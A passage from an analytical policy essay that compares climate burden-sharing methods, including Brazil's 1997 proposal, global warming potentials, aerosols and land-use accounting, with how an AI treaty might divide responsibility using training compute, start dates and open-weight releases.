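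This is probably the best of the six, because it does not depend on when countries learned that emissions were harmful and does not ask anyone to give up more than they gained. But it requires estimating how much each country has benefited from its past emissions, which is harder than calculating the emissions. Caney concedes that many of the early emitters are dead, so making polluters pay cannot cover their emissions.

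The United States told the Court that customary international law contains no strict liability for cross-border environmental harm. States have accepted such liability only by treaty, for example for damage from space objects, oil spills and nuclear accidents. This argument concerns existing law, so states can still agree to stricter rules. Negotiators writing a new treaty on climate or AI can choose any start date that enough governments will accept.

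### How quickly AI's past shrinks

For AI, simple arithmetic removes much of the problem. Suppose that an activity has always grown by a factor *g* each year. The running total then grows by the same factor, so *T* years ago it was *g* to the power −*T* of what it is today:

part of the total older than *T* years = g^(−T)

When an activity grows at a steady rate, half of its cumulative total is always older than the time the activity takes to double. At 2% growth a year, doubling takes 35 years. Carbon dioxide fits this pattern fairly well. In the figures Caney cites, emissions from fuel and cement grew by about 2% a year from 1970 to 2006, and half of everything emitted since 1751 dates from after the mid-1970s.

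AI grows much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year. With these rates, the formula gives:

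| Activity | Growth per year | Half the total is older than | Older than two years | Older than five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 2% | 35 years | 96% | 91% |
| AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 16% | 1% |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 6 months | 6% | 0.1% |
| Frontier training compute | 5-fold | 5 months | 4% | 0.03% |

If emissions grow 2% a year, total emissions to date equal about fifty years of emissions at the current rate, while if training compute grows fivefold a year, all the compute ever used for training equals about seven and a half months of use at the current rate.

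The start date therefore hardly affects a state's share of training compute. Excluding training more than two years old would change any state's share by at most about four percentage points, and by that much only if one state had done nearly all the early training. The start date matters a little more when counting chips, but a later date would not favour the leader as it does in climate. The United States started early, but its share of new AI computing power is still rising, so a late start date would slightly raise its total share.

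These figures assume steady growth, and the rate for frontier models describes only the largest training runs. Growth may also slow, because part of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and the share older than two years would rise from 4% to 8%.

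A treaty that froze training compute at its current level would give the past more weight, but only briefly. After one year, about 38% of the total would date from before the freeze, falling to 11% after five years.

### What persists in AI

Compute is an input to AI development, and some of the outputs last much longer. Chips are the simplest case. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that they generally last for several years, though experts disagree about how many, and that many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running. Growth in shipments affects the age of the stock much more than wear does. Even if chips never wore out, only 16% of the stock would be more than two years old. If their number declined with a decay time of five years, that share would fall to about 11%.

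Open-weight models last as long as anyone keeps a copy, but they soon become outdated. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was about as capable at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Whether an old model still adds to the risk depends on the kind of danger. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as defenders fix those flaws, but one that can explain how to make a pathogen stays dangerous until there is a vaccine or other defence.

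Published research has the longest-lasting effects. Most language models still use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Training the largest model in their paper took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of what the largest training runs use today. Counting compute would give this work almost no weight, although nearly every later model depends on it.

Holding the United States responsible for everything that anyone has since built on the transformer would go too far. If one team misses a discovery, another will probably make it a few years later, whereas a tonne of coal that one country leaves in the ground may stay there. The first team mainly makes the discovery happen sooner. That limits how long old research should count, but nobody can measure the limit with any confidence, and one government could honestly put it at one year and another at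 ten.

Counting published research toward a state's responsibility would also give states a reason to keep research secret, including research on safety. Climate metrics have no real equivalent, since nobody benefits from the carbon dioxide itself.

### Is AI risk a stock or a flow?

Warming comes from an accumulated stock of gas, and AI risk is only partly like this. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can shut it down, which ends most of the danger. This part of the risk is a flow that depends on what companies are doing now, so this year's figures are enough to describe it. Released or stolen model weights can't be recalled, so they accumulate as a stock. Chips are in between, because they last for years but inspectors could seal them or switch them off.

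A risk of catastrophe can also pass without leaving any damage. If a state's developers ran a 1% risk of disaster in 2025 and nothing happened, that danger is over, whereas carbon dioxide from 2025 will warm the planet for centuries. One can still punish the gamble as reckless conduct, just as courts punish drunk drivers who hit nobody, but a formula that divides up a remaining effect can't be applied to it.

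A single start date for all AI activities therefore makes little sense. For training and deployment, a treaty could count only the latest year or two and miss almost nothing. For released models, the release date matters less than whether the model is still dangerous, so negotiators would do better to list the models concerned than to choose a start year.

### When did states know about AI risk?

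Applying the argument from ignorance to AI also requires a date, and there are several candidates. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine could design ever more intelligent successors. Like Arrhenius, they were individual scientists reasoning about something that did not yet exist.

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, is the closest parallel to the IPCC's 1990 report.

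| Possible date of knowledge | Frontier training compute used before it, as a part of all used by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1965, Good's paper | Practically none |
| May 2023, statement by researchers and company heads | 0.3% |
| November 2023, Bletchley Declaration | 0.7% |
| January 2025, International AI Safety Report | 5% |

These percentages again assume fivefold growth a year. Even with the latest start date, 95% of the compute came after states had been warned. By contrast, a 1990 start date for climate leaves out more than half of all emissions. The Bletchley Declaration is probably the best start date for AI, because governments signed it, including those of the two countries with the most compute. Their signatures matter because governments and ordinary people may be expected to know different things. Wündisch (2017), in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance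 after 1990*, argues that individuals, unlike governments, may still have been excusably ignorant about the climate after 1990.

States are more likely to argue that even now nobody knows whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Experts still disagree about this, whereas by 1990 most climate scientists at least agreed on the direction of change. In its comments to the Court, the United States accepted that awareness of a risk is enough to trigger a duty, which would cover AI since Bletchley. But it also said that the probability and likely size of the harm matter, and a government that considers an AI catastrophe remote could use that to argue that it owes very little. Caney left open how much less someone should pay for a danger they only suspected, and that question would therefore apply to nearly everything in an AI treaty, not just to the early years.

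Negotiators should avoid a start date in the future. If counting began only when a treaty entered into force, nothing states did before then would count, and they would have a reason to buy chips, finish large training runs and release models during the talks. Frontier compute is growing fivefold a year, so after two years of talks, 96% of all the training ever done would have taken place during them. A date shortly before the talks begin would remove that incentive and leave out very little of the past.

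## Which gases or AI activities to count, and how to convert between them

A start date determines which years count, but negotiators must also decide which activities count in those years. If they include more than one, they need a conversion rate to add them together. For example, they must decide how many tonnes of carbon dioxide count as much as one tonne of methane, or how many model releases count as much as one training run.

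### Converting methane into carbon dioxide

In Brazil's 1997 figures, methane warms the surface 58 times as strongly as carbon dioxide, but only 8% of it is left after 30 years, compared with 80% of the carbon dioxide. A single conversion rate between the two gases therefore makes sense only for a stated period.

The usual rate is global warming potential, or GWP. It is the heat that a tonne of a gas traps over a fixed period, divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. With Brazil's constants, the rate for methane over H years is

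GWP(H) = 58 × [12.2 (1 − e^(−H/12.2))] ÷ [140 (1 − e^(−H/140))]

The two square brackets are the tonne-years that a tonne of each gas spends in the air. The result depends heavily on H:

| Period | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equal to one tonne of methane |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 48 |
| 20 years | 31 |
| 100 years | 10 |
| 500 years | 5 |

Current official values are higher, about 80 over 20 years and 27 to 30 over 100, because scientists have raised their estimate of methane's strength as a greenhouse gas and now also count side effects such as the ozone it helps to form. The pattern is the same, though, and no physical fact determines which row to use. A government worried about heatwaves in the 2040s has reason to prefer 20 years, while one worried about melting ice sheets has reason to prefer a much longer period.

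Governments settled on a 100-year period for converting other gases into their carbon dioxide equivalent. Beynon and colleagues note that the IPCC adopted this period in its guidelines for national inventories, although its fifth assessment report did not explicitly recommend it. At the 100-year rate, carbon dioxide makes up 73% of the world's annual emissions, methane 19%, nitrous oxide 5.5% and fluorinated industrial gases 2.8%. Switching to the 20-year rate would raise methane's share to roughly 40%, even if countries emitted exactly the same gases.

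### Whether temperature removes the choice

Brazil's proposal, in the version that the UNFCCC posted online, would count each gas by the warming it causes "over a given period", so it still requires choosing a time horizon. Brazil nevertheless claimed there that calculating temperature "replaces completely" the GWP and avoids an arbitrary time horizon.

That period is also a horizon, because the running total of concentrations in Brazil's first formula is the same sum that GWP uses. A calculation that ends in 2020 therefore converts a tonne of methane from 1990 at the 30-year rate, about 24, and a tonne from 2015 at the 5-year rate of 48. Brazil had replaced one fixed horizon with one that is shorter for emissions closer to the end date, which it took from the Berlin Mandate.

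Brazil's claim holds up better for the past than for the future. A calculation of who caused today's warming ends today, so nobody has to choose a time horizon. A government deciding whether to cut methane or carbon dioxide next year still has to choose how far ahead to look, and Brazil wanted to use its formula for both purposes.

A newer method, GWP*, tries to make converted methane follow the temperature more closely. If a country emits the same amount of methane every year, about as much decays as it adds, so the concentration stays roughly level and causes little further warming. The same steady emission of carbon dioxide would keep building up. GWP* therefore charges mainly for changes in methane emissions. In a common version, with a 100-year GWP of 28, the carbon dioxide equivalent of a year's methane is

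28 × (4 × emissions now − 3.75 × emissions 20 years ago)

Three invented countries that each emit 100 tonnes of methane today come out very differently:

| Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | With GWP over 100 years | With GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 2,800 | 5,950 |
| 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 2,800 | 700 |
| 150 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 2,800 | −4,550 |

The third country counts as though it were removing carbon dioxide from the air. This roughly matches its effect on temperature, since the amount of its methane in the air is shrinking. But using the same method to assign duties favours countries that already had large herds and leaky gas fields when the count began. A new herd emitting 100 tonnes of methane a year counts as 11,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for its first two decades and 700 a year after that. If the count starts after those two decades, it leaves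 out 224,000 tonnes, which would take 320 years to build up at the lower rate.

An early start date mostly removes the unfairness, because the count then includes the years when the herds grew. Beynon and colleagues use warming estimates from Matthew Jones and colleagues, which combine GWP* with a start date of 1850.

### Who gains and who loses

Counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels raises the rich OECD countries' share of warming by 21 percentage points and lowers Asia's by 14, according to the MATCH report that the UNFCCC circulated. It leaves out methane, nitrous oxide and emissions from clearing land, all of which were already substantial in developing countries fairly early on.

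With land use included, more recent estimates by Beynon and colleagues put Annex I's share since 1850 at 51–54% for carbon dioxide alone, 49–51% for all gases converted at the 100-year rate, and 46% by contribution to temperature. Excluding land use raises the carbon dioxide figure to 62%, so most of the gap between the narrowest and widest counts comes from land use rather than from the other gases.

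Adding the other gases lowers Annex I's share by only about three percentage points. Measuring by temperature instead of the 100-year rate lowers it by another three to five, so the conversion method matters at least as much as including the gases. This is probably because the temperature measure gives almost no weight to methane emitted in 1900 and a great deal to methane emitted in 2015, and more of the recent methane comes from developing countries. The comparison is inexact because the temperature series omits the fluorinated gases.

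Small additions can matter to individual regions. Ozone precursors are pollutants, such as nitrogen oxides from engines, that react in sunlight to form ozone, a greenhouse gas. Including them and similar gases raises the Middle East's share of warming from 2.0% to 2.4%, which would increase the region's bill by a fifth if a treaty charged states in proportion to their shares.

Counting more gases also means relying on less certain data. Beynon and colleagues quote IPCC estimates that put the uncertainty in global emissions at ±8% for carbon dioxide from fuel and industry, ±30% for methane and ±60% for nitrous oxide. A country with many farms and little industry could reasonably complain that its share depends on the least reliable numbers.

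The list of gases depended on existing treaties as well as physics. Brazil's draft covered only gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", which excluded chlorofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Diplomats left them out because another treaty already dealt with them. This made administrative sense, but it also favoured Annex I countries, because rich countries had used most of these gases.

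### Pollution that cools the planet

Burning coal and oil also releases sulphur dioxide, which forms fine particles, or aerosols, that reflect sunlight and cool the surface for the week or two they stay in the air. The same particles damage people's hearts and lungs. A full account of a country's effect on temperature would subtract this cooling, and so give the country credit for air pollution.

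China is the most important case. In *Source attributions of radiative forcing by regions, sectors, and climate forcers*, Su, Tachiiri and colleagues (2020) counted greenhouse gases, aerosols, other pollutants and changes in how much sunlight the land reflects. For each source, they ran a simple climate model once with all emissions and once with that source reduced by 0.1%. They then divided the total among the sources in proportion to the differences. They measured radiative forcing rather than temperature.

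By 2016 China accounted for 12% (±4 points) of the total, compared with about 17% for the United States and 15% for the European Union. An earlier Chinese study with similar methods put China at 10% (±4 points) for the period to 2010. China's aerosols had a large cooling effect, which offset roughly all the warming from its methane, nitrous oxide and other pollutants besides carbon dioxide. Its net total is therefore close to what carbon dioxide alone would give.

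The credit disappears when the air gets cleaner. In scenarios that limit warming to 2°C, Su and colleagues project that China's forcing will rise from 0.25 to 0.41 watts per square metre. By their central estimate, carbon dioxide explains only about half of that rise, and much of the rest is probably lost cooling. China's measured contribution would rise partly because it had reduced air pollution that harmed people in its cities.

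There is a good case for including aerosols when explaining past warming, since most of the models that Höhne and colleagues compared overestimated that warming without them. The case for letting aerosols reduce a country's duties is much weaker, because a coal plant's cooling effect ends within weeks of its closure, while its carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Negotiators could count aerosols in the historical calculation but refuse to let new ones offset new emissions. Even the historical credit would be rough, because the effect of aerosols depends on where they are released, and Su and colleagues' model ignores location.

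### What an AI list could include

At least five activities could plausibly add to the danger from AI. Each has a different natural unit, if it has one at all:

| Activity | Natural unit | Problem in adding it to training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | Arithmetic operations | None |
| Running models | Operations, or amount of text produced | Uses an ability instead of creating one |
| Releasing weights | Number of models, perhaps graded by capability | The training has already counted once |
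| Publishing methods | None | Involves almost no computing |
| Exporting chips | Chips, or their computing power | The buyer's training would count a second time |

Counting only training would be simple, but it would miss a growing share of the relevant AI activity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers can now make a finished model more capable by using more compute when it runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer. A training-only count would also overlook a state that trained no models but hosted enormous numbers of capable AI agents.

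Training and running a model can both be measured in arithmetic operations, but adding the two totals without conversion would be like adding tonnes of methane to tonnes of carbon dioxide. An operation used in training helps create a model that people may use for a year or more, while the effect of an operation used to run the model is mostly over within seconds. The fair conversion rate therefore depends on how long the model is expected to be used, just as methane's global warming potential (GWP) depends on the time horizon chosen.

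One possible conversion rate for released weights is the training compute that recipients save. If a model took 10²⁵ operations to train, its release would count as 10²⁵ operations for each recipient who would otherwise have trained something similar. This rule has the advantage of using a single unit, but almost none of the people who download a model could have trained it themselves. It would therefore assign little to a release that gave thousands of people a dangerous ability for the first time. Counting every download at full value would assign too much, since most users are harmless.

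Published methods are even harder to count. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older design to the transformer. If publishing a method counted as all the compute it later saved others, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer would outweigh nearly everything else on the list.

Expected harm would in principle be the right common measure for AI activities, as temperature is for gases, but there is no accepted model of it. States would therefore have to rely on expert judgement or bargaining. The climate precedent for bargaining is fairly encouraging, because governments have used the 100-year GWP for decades even though the choice of 100 years is a convention. They could do so partly because scientists had worked out the conversion rates between gases for any period governments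 might pick. AI negotiators would have to devise the conversion rates themselves as well as choose the period.

Some AI activities lower risk, much as aerosols lower warming. Examples include publishing safety research and running models to find and repair flaws in software. Credit for these activities is easier to defend than credit for sulphur dioxide, because the benefit is usually deliberate and can last. But it is also easier to abuse, because the same research often makes models both safer and more useful, and a developer would have a strong incentive to report all of it as safety work.

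### An invented example with two states

Suppose that a treaty counts training compute and open-weight releases, and that only two states matter. North has used 100 units of training compute and released one model. South has used 40 units and released seven models. All of these numbers are invented. The states' shares depend on how many units of compute a release is worth:

| Units per release | North's total | South's total | North's share | South's share |
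|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 75 | 58% | 42% |
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 120 | 180 | 40% | 60% |

The ranking reverses at 10 units of compute per release, which is North's lead in compute (60) divided by South's lead in releases (6). If the two states were splitting a $1 billion cost, moving from the first rate to the last would save North about $183 million. Both governments could calculate this before the talks began, so North would argue that releases are very dangerous and South would argue that they are nearly harmless.

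The same can happen with gases, but within limits. Using a 20-year time horizon instead of a 100-year one changes the rate for converting methane to carbon dioxide by a factor of about three. With AI, experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about how many computing operations a model release is worth, and no measurement would narrow the gap.

One option is to avoid a single total. The Montreal Protocol sorts ozone-destroying chemicals into groups, converts between chemicals within a group, and sets separate limits for each group. An AI treaty could put training and running models in one group, since they at least share a unit, and have separate rules for releases. This works for setting limits but not for dividing a budget, because each state would then need one overall share.

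### An operation achieves more every year

Negotiators could also count only training, much as Brazil used fossil carbon dioxide to represent all greenhouse gas emissions. But the value of a training operation as a unit would still change over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each one.

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Researchers often correct for this with "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency. At Ho's central rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in December 2026 counts 100 times as much as one of the same size in December 2024. At the ends of his interval, it counts 4 times or 2,500 times as much.

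By comparison, the official 100-year conversion rate for methane has risen from 21 in the mid-1990s to between 27 and 30 today. The change inconvenienced people who compile inventories, but it did not make old totals meaningless.

The range is wide because developers often keep their training compute secret, and because benchmarks stop being informative once models score close to the maximum. The statistical methods also have weaknesses. Ho says that one of his earlier papers assumed all laboratories had equally good algorithms and data at any moment, and that a critic, Parker Whitfill, showed the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. At the fast end of the range, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, finds that the compute needed to match a given capability halves every two months. That estimate tracks the most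 compute-efficient model at each level of capability and combines the levels using subjective weights.

A single yearly correction might be wrong even if everyone agreed on the average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the gains from better algorithms depend strongly on the size of the training run. For small runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of these gains may have amounted to only 20-fold, less than hardware achieved in the same time. Ho reports that the same line of research implies a gain of more than 20,000-fold for runs of 10²³ operations, though this figure is extrapolated from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸. A state with a few huge training runs would therefore need a different correction from a state with many small ones, even if their total compute were equal.

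Running models is no easier to measure in a stable unit. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The rate of decline varies by task, from 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It also slows over time, from about 75-fold a year when models first reach a level of performance to less than fivefold two years later.

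Other methods give much lower figures. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analyzed posted prices for more than 3,000 models and found that they fell by about a tenth a year using the method statistical agencies apply to software, and by about half after adjusting for quality. The price per completed task had stopped falling because newer models produce far more text for each answer. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the yearly rate changed by two-thirds. A conversion rate requires knowing how much better one model is than another, and experts can disagree about this even when they agree almost perfectly on the ranking.

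Even hardware totals depend on what is measured. Epoch AI's page of recent findings, *Our latest work*, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, so two states with equal computing power could support quite different numbers of agents.

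The drift has little effect on states' shares within a single year if all developers use similar methods, because the correction then multiplies every state's total by the same number and cancels out, as climate sensitivity did in Brazil's formula. It does not cancel out when some states' methods are behind. If methods improve tenfold a year, a state whose methods are six months out of date needs about 3.2 times as many operations to train an equally capable model, so a charge per operation would make it pay about 3.2 times as much for the same danger.

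Effective compute would correct this only if inspectors knew how efficient each developer's methods were, and companies guard that information closely. Raw operations over the latest year are probably the less bad choice for dividing costs, because their errors would be moderate and every state could check the figures.

Fixed thresholds have no such cancellation, so governments would have to keep lowering them. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year and points out that dangerous training would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors could no longer use compute counts to decide where to look.

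## Land use, and AI activities that are hard to measure

Governments tax fuel and record its sale, so they know fairly well how much carbon dioxide it produces. Nobody keeps comparable records for forests. Land-use emissions are the greenhouse gases released or absorbed through deforestation, farming of new land and forest regrowth. They are the least certain large item in calculating countries' contributions. They also come largely from countries that burn little fuel, so counting them changes which countries appear responsible.

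### How forests release and absorb carbon

When farmers clear a forest, they usually burn part of the wood, which releases its carbon into the air at once. Roots and debris release more as they rot over the following years, and ploughing releases carbon from the soil. If the farmers later abandon the land, a new forest can reabsorb the carbon, but only over many decades.

In a hypothetical example, a hectare of forest holds 200 tonnes of carbon. Clearing it releases 100 tonnes in the first year and the rest later, while a regrowing hectare absorbs 4 tonnes a year. If a country clears one hectare and lets forest regrow on another, it releases 96 tonnes more than it absorbs that year, but a map of net changes in forest area would show no change.

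Researchers use four main methods to estimate these flows:

| Method | What it starts from | Does it count extra growth caused by a changing climate and more carbon dioxide? |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping model | A history of clearing, logging and abandonment, with a schedule of losses and regrowth for each | No |
| Process model | Simulated photosynthesis, respiration and decay | Yes, though researchers can separate it out |
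| National inventory | Surveys of land area and of the carbon it holds | Yes, on land the country calls managed |
| Inverse model | Measurements of carbon dioxide in the air | Yes, but it cannot separate the causes |

Inverse models can check the total for a continent, but they cannot show whether the gas came from a forest or a power station, and they give little information about which country it came from.

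In the MATCH group's joint paper on forests, *Can we reconcile differences in estimates of carbon fluxes from land-use change*, Ito, Penner and colleagues (2008) compared seven sets of emission estimates and six sets of land-cover data for the 1990s. They found that researchers who started from the same cropland history still got significantly different changes in forest area, because they made different assumptions about what had grown there before. One dataset used map squares about 300 kilometres wide, so clearing and regrowth within a square partly cancelled out.

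### Official reports with the opposite sign

Ito and colleagues combined the models into one estimate. The MATCH summary that the UNFCCC circulated gives it as 0.96 billion tonnes of carbon released a year. Countries' own reports to the convention added up to 0.24 billion tonnes absorbed. The published paper gives the models' estimate as 0.9 billion tonnes released, with a range from 0.6 billion absorbed to 1.8 billion released, so it is not quite certain that there was a net release. Emissions from fuel and industry in the same decade were 6.4 billion tonnes a year, give or take 0.4.

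Part of the gap comes from the definition of a human-caused emission. *Differences in anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions estimates explained* (Lamb, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three influences on land. People affect it directly by clearing or planting, and indirectly by changing the climate and the air, while lightning fires and pests would affect it anyway. Bookkeeping models count only the direct effects, but national inventories count all three on "managed" land.

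Suppose nobody has cut a forest for a century, but it absorbs an extra tonne of carbon per hectare each year because the air holds more carbon dioxide. A bookkeeping model counts none of that extra tonne, while an inventory counts all of it if the government classes the forest as managed. The official definition of managed forest can include national parks and areas where the state fights fires, and most Annex I countries class all their forest as managed. They therefore get credit for growth that their own past emissions helped to cause.

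In the two process models that Ito and colleagues examined, climate change and extra carbon dioxide led plants and soils to absorb 0.9 to 1.4 billion tonnes a year. This roughly equals the gap between the models and the official reports, but the match may be partly coincidence, since they also found country-specific causes of the gap. For example, the American inventory included soil carbon only for forests, and the Brazilian one treated all the carbon in a felled forest as released immediately.

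Lamb and colleagues still find a gap of 8.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year between inventories and bookkeeping models for the decade to 2023. Estimates of the net effect of land use range from 3.72 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide absorbed a year to 5.21 billion released. The gap equals 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon, twice the gap in the 1990s, although the datasets differ.

The choice of convention also changes the world total. Lamb and colleagues calculated average annual emissions for 2014 to 2023 in three ways, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

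| Convention | Main use | World total |
|---|---|---|
| National inventories | Judging countries' pledges | 44.4 |
| Direct human effects only | Comparing the world with scenarios for limiting warming | 54.5 |
| Everything relevant to the climate, including ozone-destroying gases and more fires | Explaining the warming | 56.4 |

Land use accounts for most of the difference between the first two totals. Researchers can now use maps of managed forest to convert between the two conventions, so this part of the dispute no longer comes from a lack of knowledge. It is a policy choice about what people are responsible for, although it looks like a technical one.

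Even with an agreed definition, the measurements are poor. Beynon and colleagues cite an IPCC estimate that carbon dioxide emissions from land use are uncertain by ±70%, compared with ±8% for fuel and industry. Applying the ±70% range to the highest estimate above gives 1.6 to 8.9 billion tonnes a year.

The rules also let governments report wildfires as natural disturbances and leave both the emissions and the later regrowth out of their national totals. So far Australia and Canada have done so, according to Lamb and colleagues, while Portugal counted its severe fires of 2017. The omissions cancel out if the forest grows back fully, but if a hotter climate prevents that, the lost carbon stays in the air and appears in no country's total.

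### Which countries' shares change

The MATCH summary reports that Latin America's share of warming ranges from 8% to 14%, depending on which published dataset is used. Governments argued far more about the start date, but moving it from 1890 to 1990 lowers the share of the OECD's European members only from 14% to 11%. If a treaty charged regions in proportion to their shares, switching from the dataset with the higher Latin American figure to the one with the lower figure would cut Latin America's bill by over 40% and raise everyone else's by about 7%.

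Leaving out land use favours developing countries as a group, since it raises Annex I's share of carbon dioxide since 1850 from 51–54% to 62%. The effect on individual countries can be much larger. Höhne and colleagues calculated shares with and without land use, and with and without methane and nitrous oxide. For about a third of the countries they examined, the highest share was 5 to 90 times the lowest. The ratio was about 5 for Brazil and 2 for India. The most affected countries, such as Madagascar and Papua New Guinea, have little industry but much farming and deforestation. These ratios also reflect the choice of gases, so they overstate the effect of land use alone.

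The poor data do less harm when applied to broad groups of countries. Beynon and colleagues found that datasets can differ by more than 30% on total emissions but agree closely on the developed countries' share. They agree partly because they draw on much of the same information. Still, the finding suggests that bad land-use data could do much less harm in a treaty with two lists of countries than in one with a formula for each country.

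Better data would not settle whether including land use is fair. The EDGAR emissions database, one of the sources that Ito and colleagues compared, assumed that industrialised regions had done most of their clearing before they industrialised. A count that begins in 1850 therefore includes Brazil's conversion of forest to farmland but leaves out most of Europe's. Brazil could reasonably call this unfair. But when the clearing happened also matters physically, because much of the carbon from medieval clearing has left the air.

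### Why Brazil's figures left out its forests

Brazil's 1997 illustration counted only carbon dioxide from fuel and cement, but its proposed treaty text defined emissions as net of removals by sinks, which would have brought forests into the real calculation once governments agreed on the data. Brazil also stated that its figures were "exclusively for illustration purposes" and that using them did not mean accepting them as appropriate (UNFCCC text).

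Of the two reasons Brazil gave for the omission, only the lack of comparable country data is convincing. Brazil's own inventory of forest clearing did not come out until 2004. It compared satellite images from 1988 and 1994 and used carbon measurements from over 2,500 sites, but it left out selective logging, in which companies remove only the valuable trees. A later study that Ito and colleagues cite found that loggers affected an area equal to 60% to 123% of the area deforested each year.

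Its other reason, that the missing sources were a small part of the effect, is weak. In the model of Höhne and colleagues, carbon dioxide emitted between 1900 and 2005 caused 0.88°C of warming with land use included and 0.64°C without it, so land use accounts for over a quarter of the warming from this gas. According to edie, the Dutch evaluation of the proposal concluded that the analysis should have included land use.

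The omission also made Brazil look better, which raises the suspicion that this was its purpose. Few large economies had more to gain from counting only emissions from fuel. Brazil replied that the proposal was "neutral to Brazil, as a non-Annex I Party", because only industrialised countries would receive targets.

The proposed clean development fund supports Brazil's defence, because leaving out deforestation probably went against Brazil's short-term financial interest. Developing countries that had contributed more to warming were entitled to more of the money. Counting deforestation would probably have raised Brazil's share above 3.0%, because forests made up a larger part of emissions in Brazil than in most other developing countries. Each extra percentage point of a $16.5 billion payment would have been worth $165 million.

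Brazil's long-term interest was different. Höhne and colleagues point out that the formula could divide the burden among all countries, not just Annex I. Once governments had accepted a measure based on fuel, it would have favoured Brazil when Brazil had to take on a share. Nothing in the proposal shows that its drafters thought this far ahead, and the lack of data is enough to explain the omission. But a country that proposes a metric should expect others to check how the metric would affect it under later treaties as well as the current one.

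Experts faced the same difficulty. Höhne and colleagues used two land-use datasets, one with high emissions estimates by Richard Houghton and one with low estimates by researchers at the University of Rio de Janeiro. For Latin America in the 1990s, Houghton's method gave emissions of 793 million tonnes of carbon a year, while the Rio researchers' method gave 230 million, close to the 226 million in official reports. The Rio team's land-cover data treated all changes in Brazilian cropland as occurring on land without forest, although the UN's food agency recorded a loss of 26,800 square kilometres of Brazilian forest a year.

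This is not evidence of bias, because Houghton's estimate included more kinds of land use, and other estimates for Brazil differed by more than the two teams' did, ranging from 330 million tonnes absorbed to 430 million released. Höhne and colleagues used the average of the two datasets as their best estimate and the datasets themselves as its limits. This method is crude but sensible when one of the rival figures comes from a country with a stake in the result, because nobody has to judge motives.

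### Which AI activities resemble land use?

Land use caused so much trouble because it combined three features. It was a large source, scientists could not measure it well, and it lay mostly in different countries from the well-measured source. A small source would not have affected the shares much, and errors in a source spread across countries in the same way as fuel would largely have cancelled out. For AI, training compute plays the part of fuel, and at least three activities might play the part of forests:

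| Activity | Large source of risk? | Badly measured? | In different states from training compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight releases and modified copies | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Everyday running of models | Probably | Partly | Mostly not |
| Secret state programmes | Unknown | Yes, deliberately | Unknown |

Open-weight releases are the closest AI match to land use. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, release the most capable open-weight models of 2026. Some American companies publish weights too, but the leading American laboratories keep their strongest models closed. China therefore leads in releases, although the United States has far more computing power.

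Releases of AI models are also hard to measure. The original releases are easy to count, much as large clearings are easy to detect by satellite, but nobody can follow what happens afterwards. A hosting site can count downloads, but one download may be a server automatically fetching a file it already had, while another may end up on a thousand machines. Users can cheaply retrain a model, remove its safeguards and publish the result under a new name. Someone can then run that copy offline, where neither the original developer nor any government can see it.

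How much risk these releases add is disputed. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, which gives defenders time to prepare, but a released model has no operator who can refuse a dangerous request. A hypothetical example shows how much the answer could matter. The United States has about 88% of the combined US and Chinese computing power. Suppose releases cause a fifth of the total risk, roughly land use's share of warming in the calculation by Höhne and colleagues, and China accounts for three-quarters of the risk from releases. If the remaining risk is divided by computing power, the American share of the total falls to 75%. If the estimate for releases is as uncertain as the one for land use, ±70%, the American share could be between 69% and 84%.

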